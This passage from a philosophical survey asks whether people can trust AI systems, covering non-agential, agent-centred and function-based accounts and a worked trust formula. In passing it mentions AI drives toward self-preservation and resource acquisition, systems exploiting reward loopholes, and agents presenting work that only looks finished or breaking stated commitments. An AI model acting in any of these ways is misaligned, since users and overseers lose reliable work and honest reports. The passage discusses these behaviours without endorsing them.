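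Very young children also fit the account well. Nguyen's toddler eats whatever Nguyen hands over, which looks like a clear case of trust, but the child hardly thinks of a parent as having commitments or benevolence.

### Betrayed by the ground

Nguyen accepts that being ready to speak of betrayal is a sign of trust, and so has to explain how a thing could betray anyone. People do talk as if things could. Nguyen quotes Betty Berzon's memory of an earthquake, in which being betrayed by the ground "feels like the ultimate treachery". People also say their hands or memories have betrayed them.

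Our memories bear us no goodwill, have made us no commitments and cannot notice that we trust them. Yet Nguyen thinks that someone whose memory starts to fail feels betrayed, because a part of them has stopped working with the rest. Nguyen calls this response alienation. It is fitting because the parts of a whole ought to work together, in the way that a heart ought to pump, even though the memory has done nothing immoral. On this view, when we stop questioning an external thing, we make it something like a part of ourselves, so its failure can feel similar.

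This explains why some objects provoke stronger reactions than others. The owner of a collapsed bookshelf is annoyed, but people react more sharply when a car's steering fails or a computer mouse moves erratically, because the steering and the mouse had become part of how they act. Farmers whose rain doesn't come and gardeners whose flowers don't bloom feel disappointed rather than betrayed. Nguyen thinks closeness also explains betrayal by people better than commitment does. Payroll staff and laptop makers have commitments to us, but when they let us down, we feel furious rather than betrayed.

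Goldberg has suggested that anger at a broken phone may really be anger at the company that made it. Nguyen answers that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about what has happened to it since it was made, not what the manufacturer intended. People also trust the ground, which nobody made. The people who build machine-learning systems often do not understand how they work, so trust in such a system is hard to explain as trust in its builders.

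Nguyen's account of betrayal is less secure than the account of trust. Nguyen calls alienation "a type (or at least close neighbor)" of betrayal, but anyone who agrees with Giubilini that betrayal involves responsibility will call it only a neighbour. The two accounts also conflict. Hardly anyone questions whether their bookshelf will hold, so by Nguyen's definition most people trust their bookshelves, yet Nguyen denies that a collapsing shelf betrays them. The definition also implies that we trust the sun to rise, which Hatherley denied. Nguyen could drop the betrayal test with little loss, since the examples of the muddy field and the collision distinguish trust from reliance without it.

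Nguyen applies the account to search engines. People who trust a search engine let its ranking of results direct their attention almost as if the ranking were their own thinking, yet the owners can change the ranking without telling them. Nguyen therefore describes a new kind of gullible person, who builds every new device into their life rather than believing whatever anyone tells them. *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") extends the point to AI. A user can trust an AI system by not questioning its output on some subject, but should stay ready to suspend that trust if the system shows signs of malfunction. Users can trust a system while being ready to notice such signs, but not while constantly searching for them.

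For Nguyen, this is one form of trust, and agent-centred accounts describe another. We use one word for both, Nguyen suggests, because in both we draw other people or things into our own efforts. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further, drawing on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to describe a basic trust in people, our senses, objects and our surroundings that we need before we can form justified beliefs. On this view, trust is not reliance with some further element added.

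### Trust as a property of reliance

Mariarosaria Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010) gives a different argument that trust does not need an agent. Taddeo treats trust as a property of a relation between two parties, such as buying or delegating, rather than as a relation itself, just as a purchase can be hurried. In Taddeo's later example, Alice tells Bob that the grocery shop down the road is closed. Because Bob trusts her, he looks for another shop instead of walking there to check. The relation between them is communication, and trust affects it by saving Bob a walk.

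Taddeo developed the idea for software agents that deal with one another, such as programs that buy and sell goods. These agents have no mental states, so on this account even the trustor does not need a mind. A buying program calculates what proportion of a seller's past actions succeeded and compares the result with a threshold. If it chooses the seller because the seller's record is good enough, the purchase takes less effort and supervision, and this saving is what Taddeo calls trust. Programs that lack such a record can still trade, but without trust, as Robinson Crusoe and Friday did at first.

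Ferrario adapts this idea to people who use AI, arguing that their reliance on a system should be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. Reliance is appropriate if users follow the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong. It is efficient if they do not waste time and effort, and calibrated if they rely on the system because of what it can actually do. In this account, trust measures how efficient the reliance is.

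In Ferrario's example, a lung specialist, also called Bob, uses an AI system to look for signs of COVID-19 in X-rays. He and his colleagues all follow and overrule the system when they should. But Bob also studies the system's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. "You can never be too sure", he says. His colleagues get the same results with much less effort, so they trust the system more. Bob's trust could grow if he checked less, or if he became more confident in the system while checking just as much, for example because the hospital's rules required it. His research lowers his trust while he is doing it, but may later justify checking less.

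Ferrario concludes that "whenever there is reliance, there is also trust", even if only a little, whereas Taddeo allows that there can be dealings without trust.

### Two doctors and one diagnostic tool

Ferrario takes the formal version of this account from Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?* They begin with the stakes, S, meaning the benefit that the trustor expects on balance:

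S = pG − (1 − p)L

Here p is the trustor's confidence that the task will succeed, G is the gain if it does, and L is the loss if it fails. Confidence depends partly on m, the resources the trustor plans to use for checking. The theory has two axioms. Other things being equal, people who check more trust less, and people who check the same amount trust more when the stakes are higher.

To get a number, Loi and colleagues assume that each small increase in checking lowers trust, and lowers it more when trust is high and less when the stakes are high. In the version they use for their own worked example, trust, t, falls at the rate t²/S as m increases, starting from 1 when there is no checking. Solving this equation gives

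t = 1 / (1 + I)

where I is the integral of 1/S from no checking up to m. If confidence rises in a straight line with checking, at the rate they assume, I is simply the natural logarithm of S/S₀, where S₀ is what the stakes would be without any checks.

Suppose Dr Okoro and Dr Lind each have 100 scans to read this week and use the same diagnostic tool. Checking a scan by hand takes six minutes. Okoro checks five scans and Lind checks forty. Both value a good week, in which the labels are correct, at ten hours of work and a bad week at minus ten. Both would be 75% confident of a good week without any checks, so S₀ is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10, which is 5. Each hour of checking adds five percentage points to their confidence.

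| | Dr Okoro | Dr Lind |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent checking (m) | 0.5 | 4 |
| Confidence in a good week (p) | 77.5% | 95% |
| Stakes (S) | 5.5 | 9 |
| Trust (t) | 1 / (1 + ln 1.1) = 0.91 | 1 / (1 + ln 1.8) = 0.63 |

Lind is more confident of a good week but trusts the tool less, because much of that confidence comes from Lind's own checking. If Lind became 90% confident of a good week even without checks, and hospital rules still required forty checks, Lind's trust would rise to 0.70. The figures do not show whether either doctor is right to trust the tool. If it makes many mistakes and Okoro misses them, Okoro's trust is high but Okoro's reliance on the tool is not appropriate.

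The formula works badly for people who do not check at all. Suppose Dr Reyes is worried about the tool and only 51% confident in it, but has no time to check anything. The stakes are just above zero. The formula still gives a trust score of 1, the maximum, as it does for anyone who does no checking and has positive stakes. If Reyes found half an hour to check five scans, trust would drop to 0.44. Loi and colleagues say that people who rely on something for lack of alternatives, and expect little of it, have low trust, but their formula does not give that result for Reyes. Nguyen's account handles the case better, because a doctor can question every label without having time to check any.

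### Information sources and ladders

Okoro and Lind trust the tool to be right about scans. Alvarado (2023), in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, argues that AI can properly receive only this kind of trust, epistemic trust, which is trust in something purely for its ability to provide information. This is because AI is primarily an epistemic technology, which people design and use to extend what they can know, whereas a bulldozer extends what they can lift. On this view, trusting AI in any other way may be a sign of conceptual confusion. Alvarado leaves open whether AI can in fact be trusted even for information.

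According to Alvarado, we should not model trust in AI on trust between people in general, or on trust in doctors as people who care for us. Hatherley agrees in part. If Brendan's diagnosis came from a program, he could trust the diagnosis but could not trust the program to care for him as Dr Smith does. Restricting trust in AI to information is harder to defend for systems that act, such as Taddeo's example of a refrigerator that orders food by itself. If the milk does not arrive, the owner can complain without claiming that the refrigerator was wrong about anything.

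Tallant (2019), in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that people do trust ladders to hold their weight, and that this is a problem for mainstream theories, which rule out trust in inanimate objects or ignore it. The title's advice against trusting a ladder makes sense only if trusting one is possible. Trusting a ladder may therefore be a mistake, but the idea is as coherent as trusting a swindler.

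### What each account lets us trust

These accounts differ on ordinary objects as well as on AI. Loi and colleagues define reliance more narrowly than Ferrario does, requiring two agents with a shared goal. By their definition, Kant's neighbours did not rely on him, since he was not trying to help them set their clocks. Taken literally, it also means that people cannot rely on ladders, which have no goals. Ferrario's broader definition counts both cases as reliance.

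| Thing relied on | Nguyen | Ferrario | Loi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rope, by an experienced climber | Trusted | Trusted, usually a lot | Not trusted; it has no goal |
| Mud, by a walker testing each step | Distrusted | Trusted a little | Not trusted; it has no goal |
| A bookshelf that nobody thinks about | Trusted, though its collapse is no betrayal | Trusted a lot | Not trusted; it has no goal |
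| The tide, by a sailor who keeps checking it | Distrusted | Trusted to some degree | Not trusted; it has no goal |
| A search engine whose ranking a user simply follows | Trusted | Trusted a lot | Trusted only if it is an agent that shares the user's goal |

Taddeo's account covers software agents that others choose for their good record. Alvarado's claim would allow us to trust the search engine as a source of information, and Tallant's argument covers the ladder and presumably the rope. Surveys of speakers can test how well each of these predictions matches the way people talk.

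### Do these accounts only rename reliance?

An agent-centred philosopher can accept every example so far and deny that any of them involves trust, objecting that non-agential philosophers have only picked out one kind of reliance and called it trust. Requiring non-agential philosophers to mention motives would beg the question, since they deny that trust involves them. But it is fair to ask them how trusting something differs from merely relying on it, and to require that their answer allow people to rely on it equally with or without trust.

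Ferrario's account meets this demand only in part. Okoro and Lind rely on the same tool but trust it to different degrees, so the measure of trust is not just a measure of reliance. But on this account, nobody can rely on anything without trusting it at least slightly. Ferrario would have to say that Baier's customers still trust the poisoned shop, and may trust it a good deal if they cannot test the food. Ferrario admits that the account may seem to downgrade trust, but considers it a strength that trust rests on the uncontroversial idea of reliance and that researchers can measure it. Ferrario also says that critics are importing expectations from relations between people. That may answer those who insist on goodwill, but not Baier, whose customers are people relying on other people.

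Taddeo allows reliance without trust, as between Crusoe and Friday. Trust differs in that the trustor chose the trustee for its good record and saves effort as a result. Ryan would call this well-founded reliance, and Taddeo's account offers little basis for a reply beyond the saved effort. Alvarado's claim is about what we may trust AI for, and does not by itself explain how trusting a thermometer differs from relying on its readings. Nguyen's account could explain the difference, since it has a version for sources of information, which we trust when we do not question the information they give us. Tallant calls the distinction between mere reliance and a richer, morally loaded trust "alleged", and so does not accept the objection's starting point.

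Nguyen's account fully meets the demand. The walker relies on the mud, and the nervous climber relies on the rope, but neither trusts what they rely on. Ordinary advice depends on the same distinction. Nguyen quotes a trail-running manual that warns runners not to trust stiles and wooden bridges. Runners often have to cross them anyway, so the warning means that they should slow down and watch their feet, not that they should avoid relying on them.

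A critic can still call the experienced climber's attitude "unquestioning reliance" and reserve "trust" for people. Nguyen cares more about the state of mind than about its name, so he would lose little by this. But the critic would also need a new word for the opposite state. Viehoff points out that narrow accounts of trust limit our ability to distrust things as well as to trust them, and "unreliable" is not an adequate substitute. Bob the lung specialist knows that the evidence supports his AI system's accuracy. He thinks it is reliable and relies on it, but he cannot stop checking it. Most people would say that he does not trust it.

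## The view that AI systems are agents enough to be trusted

Nguyen and Ferrario accommodate trust in AI by allowing trust in ropes and bookshelves too. Some philosophers think this concession is unnecessary. They hold that we can trust only agents, but argue that some AI systems are agents, or are enough like agents to be trusted. They can therefore accept most of what Ryan and Hatherley say about trust and reject only what they say about machines.

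### What Jones meant by artificial agents

When Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that we can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", she seems to have meant organisations, which lawyers sometimes call artificial persons, rather than computers. In the sentence before, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, she says that we can trust only things with wills, because nothing else can have goodwill, but that we should understand "will" generously enough to cover "firms and government bodies". Her remark therefore does not seem to be an early statement of the view that AI systems are agents enough to be trusted, though it looks like one.

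The remark still helps the defenders of AI a little. A tax office has no feelings of its own, so if it can have a will, a will does not require feelings. But the people who work there do have feelings, and the office's will may be nothing more than theirs, combined through rules and meetings. An AI system is not made up of people, so Jones's view of organisations extends to AI only if an organisation counts as an agent because of how it pursues its aims, whoever or whatever does the work. The remark does not settle whether that is so.

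### Predicting a machine by its aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to decide what counts as having aims, based on three stances we can take to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict a thermostat by tracing what temperature does to its circuit. From the design stance, we assume it works as its makers intended, and predict that the heating will come on when the room gets cold. From the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

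According to *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, Dennett held that an intentional system is anything whose behavior we can explain well by taking the intentional stance, that is, by attributing beliefs and desires to it. We can try this on anything, but it works only as far as the thing behaves rationally. *Interrogating artificial agency* describes a stricter test of whether we need to attribute beliefs and desires to make sense of what the system does. We don't need to for a thermostat, because knowing how it is designed to work is enough. But few opponents of a strong chess program could predict its next move from its code, while an opponent who assumes that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen can predict that it will move the queen.

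Starke and colleagues applied Dennett's idea to trust in *Intentional machines* (2022), a defence of trust in medical AI. They argue that AI systems contain "technically mediated intentions", which make it conceptually plausible to trust them. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* summarises their model as saying that a user should ask whether the system works under the specified conditions, how well it performs its task, and whether the "intentions" its developers gave it are compatible with the user's own.

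The last question can reveal a reason for distrust that the others cannot. Suppose an insurer builds a program to recommend treatments and tunes it to prefer cheap ones. The program may never break down, and it may be better than any doctor at finding the cheapest tolerable treatment. A doctor who learned about the tuning would still have a reason not to trust the program, unrelated to breakdowns or lack of skill, whereas a climber never has that kind of reason to distrust a rope.

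*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* itself adopts a related idea from Philip Nickel, that to trust a medical AI system is to give it discretion over a medical question. A doctor who checks every recommendation against the official guidelines gives the system no discretion and so does not trust it. This account also separates AI from ropes, because a climber can rely on a rope to save their life but cannot leave a decision to it.

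Chen defends trust in AI in a similar spirit but cites Dennett only in passing, to support the suggestion that people who call a robot vacuum "crazy" may not always be making a category mistake. Chen relies mainly on John Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. A person's belief that it is raining is about the weather in its own right, whereas a weather map is about the weather only because people use it that way. Chen claims that AI systems have at least the derived kind. Following T. W. Bynum, Chen adds that a system with sensors and the right history could have rudimentary intentional states of its own. Chen's example is a credit-scoring system that takes in bank statements and lenders' reports. If it asks a borrower for a statement, its request stays unsatisfied until the borrower sends one.

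### Whose aims are they?

An opponent can grant all this and reply that the aims are ours. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, reports Fabio Fossa's version of this objection. People choose their own goals, so whoever delegates a task to a person has to trust that person not to prefer some other goal. An AI system cannot choose goals other than those its designers set, so when it fails, it has malfunctioned rather than betrayed anyone. On this view, the doctor in the insurance case really distrusts the insurer. *Intentional machines* nearly concedes the point, since the intentions it describes come from the system's developers.

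But an aim can be an agent's own even if it came from someone else. Most honest people got their honesty from their parents, and it is still theirs. Fossa could answer that adults can reconsider what their parents taught them. But trust does not seem to depend on this, since we would hardly stop trusting a friend if we learned that she could not bring herself to lie.

A system's aims can also outlast its designers' aims. If the insurer went bankrupt and the hospital kept the program, the program would still favour cheap treatments after everyone had stopped having that aim. Chen similarly observes that artificial agents might go on dealing with one another in the absence of human beings. A system that learns from data can also end up pursuing an aim that no designer intended, so that aim cannot be the designer's.

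A more serious weakness of the intentional-stance defence is that aims are not enough for trust. Hatherley's burglar takes the intentional stance towards Jane when he predicts her movements from her wish to be at work on time, but he does not trust her. So if the defence succeeds, it shows that an AI system is the kind of thing that could have goodwill or commitments, but not that any system has them. That would still answer Metzinger's charge of nonsense. It would not satisfy philosophers who think that trust belongs to the way we deal with people as people, because Dennett's stance is a method of prediction.

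Chen tries to fill this gap by suggesting, among other things, that advanced AI systems will tend to develop drives analogous to the human will, including drives to preserve themselves and acquire resources. But these drives are poor analogues of a good will. People would naturally distrust a system bent on its own survival, so this argument, too, answers only the objection that talk of trusting AI is nonsense.

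Chen's other suggestion is more promising. Philip Pettit argues that because people want others to think well of them, being counted on gives them a reason to prove reliable. Chen suggests that developers build a similar incentive into the reward, the score that a system learns to maximise during training. Lenders, economists and government agencies would rate the credit-scoring system much as guests rate hotels, and the ratings of better-regarded raters would count for more. A system that learned to seek their esteem would respond to being counted on, which Al says narrow AI cannot do.

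Baier would object that relying on somebody's wish for good ratings is like relying on the shopkeeper's wish for profit. The system might also learn to win ratings it did not deserve, and Chen acknowledges that learning systems exploit loopholes in their rewards. Borrowers are not among the judges, so they would have no more reason to trust such a system than before, and at best only the lenders could trust it.

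For readers unconvinced by these arguments, Chen is willing to speak instead of trusting an AI "ecosystem", meaning the companies, researchers and users around a system. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) similarly requires the technology to be reliable and the people involved to be trustworthy. Both proposals make sense of the phrase "trustworthy AI", but they do so by placing the trust in people.

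### Obligations without motives

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness without appeal to motives. They hold that to be trustworthy to do something is to have a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligation to do it. George is a trustworthy babysitter if he is strongly enough disposed to do what babysitters ought to do, and how strong the disposition must be depends on the conversation. They argue that AI systems have obligations too, because these systems have functions. A heart that does not pump blood fails to do what hearts are supposed to do, even though hearts have no motives.

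An artefact can get a design function from its designers' intentions, and it keeps this function even if it never works. It can also get an etiological function from its history. Knives, for example, have the etiological function of cutting, since they still exist partly because earlier knives cut things and people benefited. Where the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give precedence to the etiological one.

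Simion and Kelp use an example to show why they want both. Someone might adapt Hawley's commitment account to AI by saying that a cancer-detection program is "committed" to whatever its design has it do. But suppose a program's design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours, or includes a line of code that makes it crash whenever it meets one. It does everything its design requires, so on the adapted account it is as trustworthy as a normal program. Simion and Kelp can say that it is less trustworthy, because such programs exist to find tumours and this one fails to. They add that Hawley lets people be trustworthy by avoiding commitments, whereas nobody would call a self-driving car trustworthy for refusing every destination.

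The appeal to history works less well for new inventions. The first system of its kind has no successful ancestors, so its only function is the one it was designed for, and the program designed to crash once again counts as trustworthy. General-purpose chatbots raise another problem. If they survive because people enjoy using them, they may be obliged to please people, and they could do that while making things up.

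Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised a similar worry about YouTube's recommendation system, which its developers optimised to keep people watching. It might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that such a system would be trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing the spread of conspiracy theories, which is not part of its function. They compare it to a gang member who is a trustworthy gang member because he promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. In their view, moral norms determine whether we should use the system, but not how trustworthy it is.

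The comparison is fair, but it also shows that the account leaves out to whom an obligation is owed, which a theory of trust should address. The gang member is trustworthy from his boss's point of view, whereas viewers who trust a recommender are counting on it to serve them. Donati similarly objects that an account based on functions omits a moral expectation. Passengers who trust a driverless car expect it to drive competently, but also to decide acceptably whom to endanger when a collision is unavoidable.

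Nyrup instead derives an AI system's obligations from the norms that ought to govern the practice it takes part in. An AI tutor would then have something like a tutor's obligations, whatever its makers intended. Kelp and Simion object that factory robots also do jobs that people used to do, yet nobody thinks moral norms apply to the robots.

Another critic, Fei Song, argued that if we can trust AI systems, they can also betray us, which seems wrong. Kelp and Simion reply that perhaps they can. In Hawley's example of the colleague with too much lunch, a failure to bring food is a betrayal if a norm required the colleague to bring it, and otherwise only a disappointment. Functions supply norms, so we can hold an AI system to expectations as well as predict what it will do. Kelp and Simion add that if machines really can't betray us, we should reject betrayal as a test of trust, because we take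 ourselves to trust our own well-kept car and distrust the neighbour's rusty one. They also cite the motto "In God we trust", since believers who think God is perfectly good trust him without seeing any risk of betrayal.

The account depends on the step from functions to obligations, which Choi disputes in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, arguing that an AI system may have a function without being obliged to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that a satnav nobody ever installs violates no obligation, because what ought to be the case is only that it works when it is running normally in normal conditions. This clarifies what the norm requires but not who is bound by it. "The heart ought to pump" describes how things should be, whereas "John ought to bring the sandwiches" describes something John has to do, and we can ask him why he didn't do it. If functions generate only norms of the first sort,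 an AI system is no more answerable than a heart or a bread knife. That is no problem for anyone who already accepts that we can trust ladders. But the account then uses the word "obligation" without an agent who is obliged, so it will not persuade philosophers who think that trust requires an agent.

### Pritchard's case that generative AI is untrustworthy

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that systems that produce text and images, such as chatbots, are not trustworthy sources of information. He gives different grounds for each of two kinds of trust. One is interpersonal trust, as when a tourist trusts the person at the information desk to give accurate directions. The other is object trust, as when a skydiver trusts a parachute to open.

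Interpersonal trust in an informant requires at least that the informant tells us what they believe. Liars fail this condition. So does a creationist who teaches evolution accurately and well because it is her job, an example Pritchard takes from Jennifer Lackey. Pritchard thinks a pupil who was raised as a creationist and changed their mind because of her lessons would feel betrayed on learning that she did not believe what she taught, even though all of it was correct. Generative AI fails for a different reason. According to Pritchard, it does not understand what it produces, so it neither believes nor disbelieves it, and in this respect it is more like a thermometer than a liar.

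That leaves object trust, which Pritchard thinks requires more than reliability. A parachute may open 99 times out of 100 and yet have a flaw that makes it nearly fail every time. It is then reliable, because it will probably open, but not safe, because it could easily fail to. Skydivers carry a second parachute for safety in this sense, even though the first one rarely fails. The same distinction applies to knowledge. Someone who concludes from the odds that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but does not know it until they read the result in a good newspaper.

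Generative AI is like the flawed parachute because it is usually accurate but also invents facts, and even sources for them, in unexpected places. Pritchard denies that these are ordinary mistakes or lies, since a chatbot normally withdraws a claim at once when someone points out that it is false. He takes this as a sign of what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", a lack of concern for whether the answer is true. We cannot gain knowledge by trusting such a system, but we can by using it and checking what it produces.

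Calling AI untrustworthy presupposes that we can trust it if we mean object trust, but not if we mean interpersonal trust. A chatbot is untrustworthy in the interpersonal sense only because, like a thermometer, it is the wrong kind of thing to trust that way, and people who trust it as they would trust a person are mistaken about what it is. A bad parachute, by contrast, is still the right kind of thing for object trust. Pritchard says that developers who removed the flaw would have made AI at least object-trustworthy. He therefore agrees with Ryan about interpersonal trust but disagrees about whether the word "trust" applies to objects, since Ryan would say that skydivers merely rely on their parachutes.

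An AI system's safety, however, depends on how easily it goes wrong, not on whether it is indifferent to the truth. A thermometer is indifferent too, and it can still be a safe guide to the temperature. How easily an AI system goes wrong varies with the system and the question. The same chatbot might be a safe source for a summary of the document in front of it and an unsafe one for legal precedents. A system that looked up its answers before giving them would have a kind of backup against error.

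Pritchard denies that AI has beliefs largely because of how the systems work. They learned from human examples, so in his view they imitate human thought without thinking. Followers of Dennett will reply that only behaviour matters. The charge of imitation is also weaker against a system that solves a problem nobody had solved, since it has no human solution to copy. Other evidence in Pritchard's paper is harder for Dennett's followers to dismiss. A system that has described a picture correctly may describe it wildly wrongly after changes that no human eye can detect. And if we explain a chatbot's answer by saying that it believes a certain book exists, we would expect it to defend that claim at least a little when challenged. *The Embodied Hijack* makes the general point that treating a system as an agent gives reliable predictions only if the underlying system is stable. On Dennett's test,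 then, whether an AI system has beliefs depends partly on how stable it is, and developers can make it more stable. Pritchard doubts that agentic AI, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, will be any different, because people usually describe it as an extension of generative AI, but he leaves the argument for another occasion.

### Long tasks and published values

When Ryan and Al limited their arguments to narrow AI, they had in mind systems such as route planners, which cannot register that anyone is trusting them. General-purpose assistants can take this into account, since a user can write "I won't have time to check this" and the assistant may then answer more carefully. Donati quotes Jones's 2012 definition of trustworthiness, on which trustworthy people are competent and would treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a "compelling reason" to do what that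 person is counting on them to do. Today's assistants arguably recognise when someone is counting on them. It is harder to establish that they treat this as a compelling reason, because a system might react to the user's sentence as a search engine reacts to an extra word. It would be better evidence if being counted on outweighed something else, for example if a system reported that it had failed when it could have handed in work that only looked finished.

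AI systems now also work on long tasks, which give them more opportunity to keep their word or break it. Suppose an AI agent says, before it starts repairing a company's software, that it will leave the customer records alone. A hundred steps later, altering the records is the quickest way to finish. If the agent still leaves them alone, its conduct looks much like keeping a commitment, and it is hard to explain without mentioning what the agent said it would do. But steady conduct alone does not amount to keeping a commitment. Kant kept regular hours for years without committing himself to his neighbours. On Hawley's account, the agent must have taken on a commitment, and a critic will say that only the company selling it has done so.

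Developers have begun to write down the values they want their systems to have. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training them, explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026 around five values, describes how its models should behave. These documents express commitments that the public can hold the companies to. On Simion and Kelp's view, they also help determine what the systems are obliged to do, because they record what the designers intended.

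On the commitment account, their significance is less clear. A staff handbook binds new employees because they accept the job, and nothing in training corresponds to accepting it. Defenders of AI could say that upbringing is the better comparison. Children come to hold their parents' values by learning them and the reasons for them, without first agreeing to adopt them, and Anthropic's document does give reasons. If so, the way to find out whether a system holds the values is to watch what it does in situations the document does not cover, or where departing from it would benefit the system and nobody seems to be looking. Reciting the values is very weak evidence of holding them, since Lackey's teacher could recite the theory of evolution without believing it.

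Anthropic also does not treat the training as proof that it has worked. When Claude's aims conflict, the constitution generally gives priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, on the grounds that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

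## The view that "trust" has several senses and we must choose among them

Pritchard distinguishes two kinds of trust to explain what is wrong with chatbots, and Faulkner counts both predictive and affective trust as trust. If the word covers more than one attitude, the question of whether people can trust AI may have no single answer. Some philosophers go further and think it is a mistake to search for the one true definition of trust. They think we should ask which definition would serve us best.

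### Trust as a contested concept

In *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, Nickel (2017) calls trust "an ambiguous and contested concept" and illustrates this with an economists' game. Francesca can give George $20, which he will turn into $80, but nothing obliges him to return any of it. Suppose she gives him the money because she thinks he regards her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. A social scientist studying cooperation will record that Francesca trusted George, but most philosophers will say she did not, because she is counting on his cunning.

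Nickel thinks the social scientists' purpose gives philosophers a reason to loosen their definitions of trust. If trust matters for understanding society, it should arise from people's needs and interests and help explain how cooperation and institutions begin. He cites the French explorer La Salle, who landed with armed men at an Illinois camp in the seventeenth century. Two chiefs held out a calumet, a ceremonial pipe, and La Salle showed one of his own. Soon the Illinois were feeding the visitors by hand. Philosophers who think trust requires a belief in the other side's goodwill must either deny that there was trust at the camp, in which case trust cannot explain how such cooperation starts, or suppose that two armed groups of strangers believed in each other's goodwill on almost no evidence.

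The argument supports definitions that allow many motives for relying on people, but it does not show that we can trust things. One definition that fits Nickel's standard well tends to exclude machines. On this definition, people who trust someone expect that relying on that person will make them more reliable, whether out of decency, concern for reputation or cunning. Nickel contrasts this with confidence, which rests on solid information about how something will behave and can be placed in objects. On this distinction, a doctor who has seen a diagnostic program label a thousand scans correctly has confidence in it but does not trust it.

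Nickel does not think that usefulness to social science determines which sense of "trust" we should choose. We let doctors decide what "arthritis" covers, and they use it only for a disease of the joints, so a patient who says that hers has spread to her thigh is mistaken. No profession has that authority over "trust". Biologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what it means, and because it has political weight, like "democracy", its meaning is for the public to decide. Philosophers' intuitions about English are not decisive either. Dutch speakers can use *betrouwbaarheid* for both "reliability" and "trustworthiness". They can still distinguish the two, but they would need more than a change of adjective to state Ryan's proposal that we replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

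People who study machines also distinguish several senses of trust. In a review of research on how people work with robots, Theresa Law and Matthias Scheutz separated performance-based trust, which is trust that a robot is competent and reliable at its task, from relation-based trust, which is trust in the robot as a social partner. Someone working beside a robot arm in a factory needs only performance-based trust, but a robot that looks after an elderly parent raises the question of both. Everett and colleagues similarly divide trust in AI into performance trust and moral trust. Performance trust is confidence that a system works well, and moral trust is confidence that it is honest, sincere or well-intentioned.

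The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks the ambiguity does harm. In *AI and Trust*, a talk at a security conference, Schneier (2025) distinguished interpersonal trust from social trust, which is about reliability and predictability in society. He said that we regularly confuse the two, that AI will make the confusion worse, and that the companies controlling AI will exploit it.

A word can have several senses without anyone having to choose among them. "Healthy", for example, means different things in "a healthy child" and "a healthy breakfast". Whether "trust" works like this is a factual question, and linguists have tests for it. Someone has to choose when a theory, questionnaire or law needs a single definition.

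### Eight conditions for a good definition

Philosophers who defend a definition of trust usually appeal to some standard without stating it. Some point to ordinary language, and others complain that a rival definition makes theories more complicated without explaining more. de Fine Licht and Brülde (2021), in *On Defining "Reliance" and "Trust"*, set out to make these standards explicit. They list eight conditions that a good definition should ideally meet:

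- **Ordinary language:** it fits the way the relevant groups use the word, and explains why they use it so.
- **Precision:** it leaves little doubt, in principle, about what counts as trust.
- **Value:** it reflects the fact that people prize trust but also think that there can be too much of it.
- **Reliability:** different observers can apply it in practice and reach the same verdict.
- **Measurability:** it allows us to say who trusts more and who trusts less.
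- **Simplicity:** it picks out a core feature instead of listing many.
- **Normative adequacy:** it helps people to make better decisions and build better institutions.
- **Explanatory power:** theories that use it explain more than they otherwise would.

de Fine Licht and Brülde doubt that any one definition can meet all eight, and say that where the conditions conflict we must decide which matter most. Their own definition requires a moral motive. To trust someone to do something is to rely on them because you judge that they see themselves as morally responsible for it. You can therefore trust a cab driver who dislikes you, provided you think she takes her duty to her passengers seriously. If you believe that a driver has this duty but doesn't recognise it, you do not really trust him, though you would blame him for letting you down. They admit that looser definitions often do better on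 precision, reliability and measurability. They see no loss in this, because anyone who needs a looser notion can use "reliance".

The list makes the dispute easier to follow, but the result depends on how the conditions are weighted. De Fine Licht and Brülde insist that a definition must allow for trust in governments and other large institutions, because talk of such trust is well established. Talk of trusting ladders and satnavs is also well established, but they limit their discussion of reliance to agents, so they never have to decide whether a definition must allow for this too. A philosopher who thought it must could start from the same eight conditions and reach a view close to Nguyen's.

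### Viehoff's four jobs

Viehoff treats the choice between agent-centred and non-agential accounts as a problem in conceptual engineering, which asks which concept we should use as well as which one we do use. He compares the work to designing wireless earphones. The designers start with requirements for size, connection and sound, and may revise them as they build.

Starting requirements that do not favour one side are hard to find. The cases that everybody accepts do not help, because the two sides disagree about whether trust between people is the only central case. The function of trust does not help either, because Al ties it to coping with dependence on other people, whereas Nguyen ties it to bringing both people and things into our own agency. Viehoff therefore collects four roles that philosophers on both sides already expect a concept of trust to play. He begins by supposing that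 everyone in a community has adopted the same concept and knows that the others have too.

| Job | How an agent-centred concept does it | How a non-agential concept does it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trust from reliance | It picks out dependence on those whom our trust can motivate | It picks out dependence that we no longer question or monitor |
| Explain behaviour | People cooperate because they respond to being trusted | People can settle on plans, and extend their abilities, because they stop checking |
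| Fit our emotional responses | Betrayal is a fitting response to an agent who lets us down | A sudden let-down by a person or a thing is more than a disappointment |
| Account for distrust | We believe that someone has a commitment but do not rely on them to keep it | We keep questioning whether the person or thing will perform |

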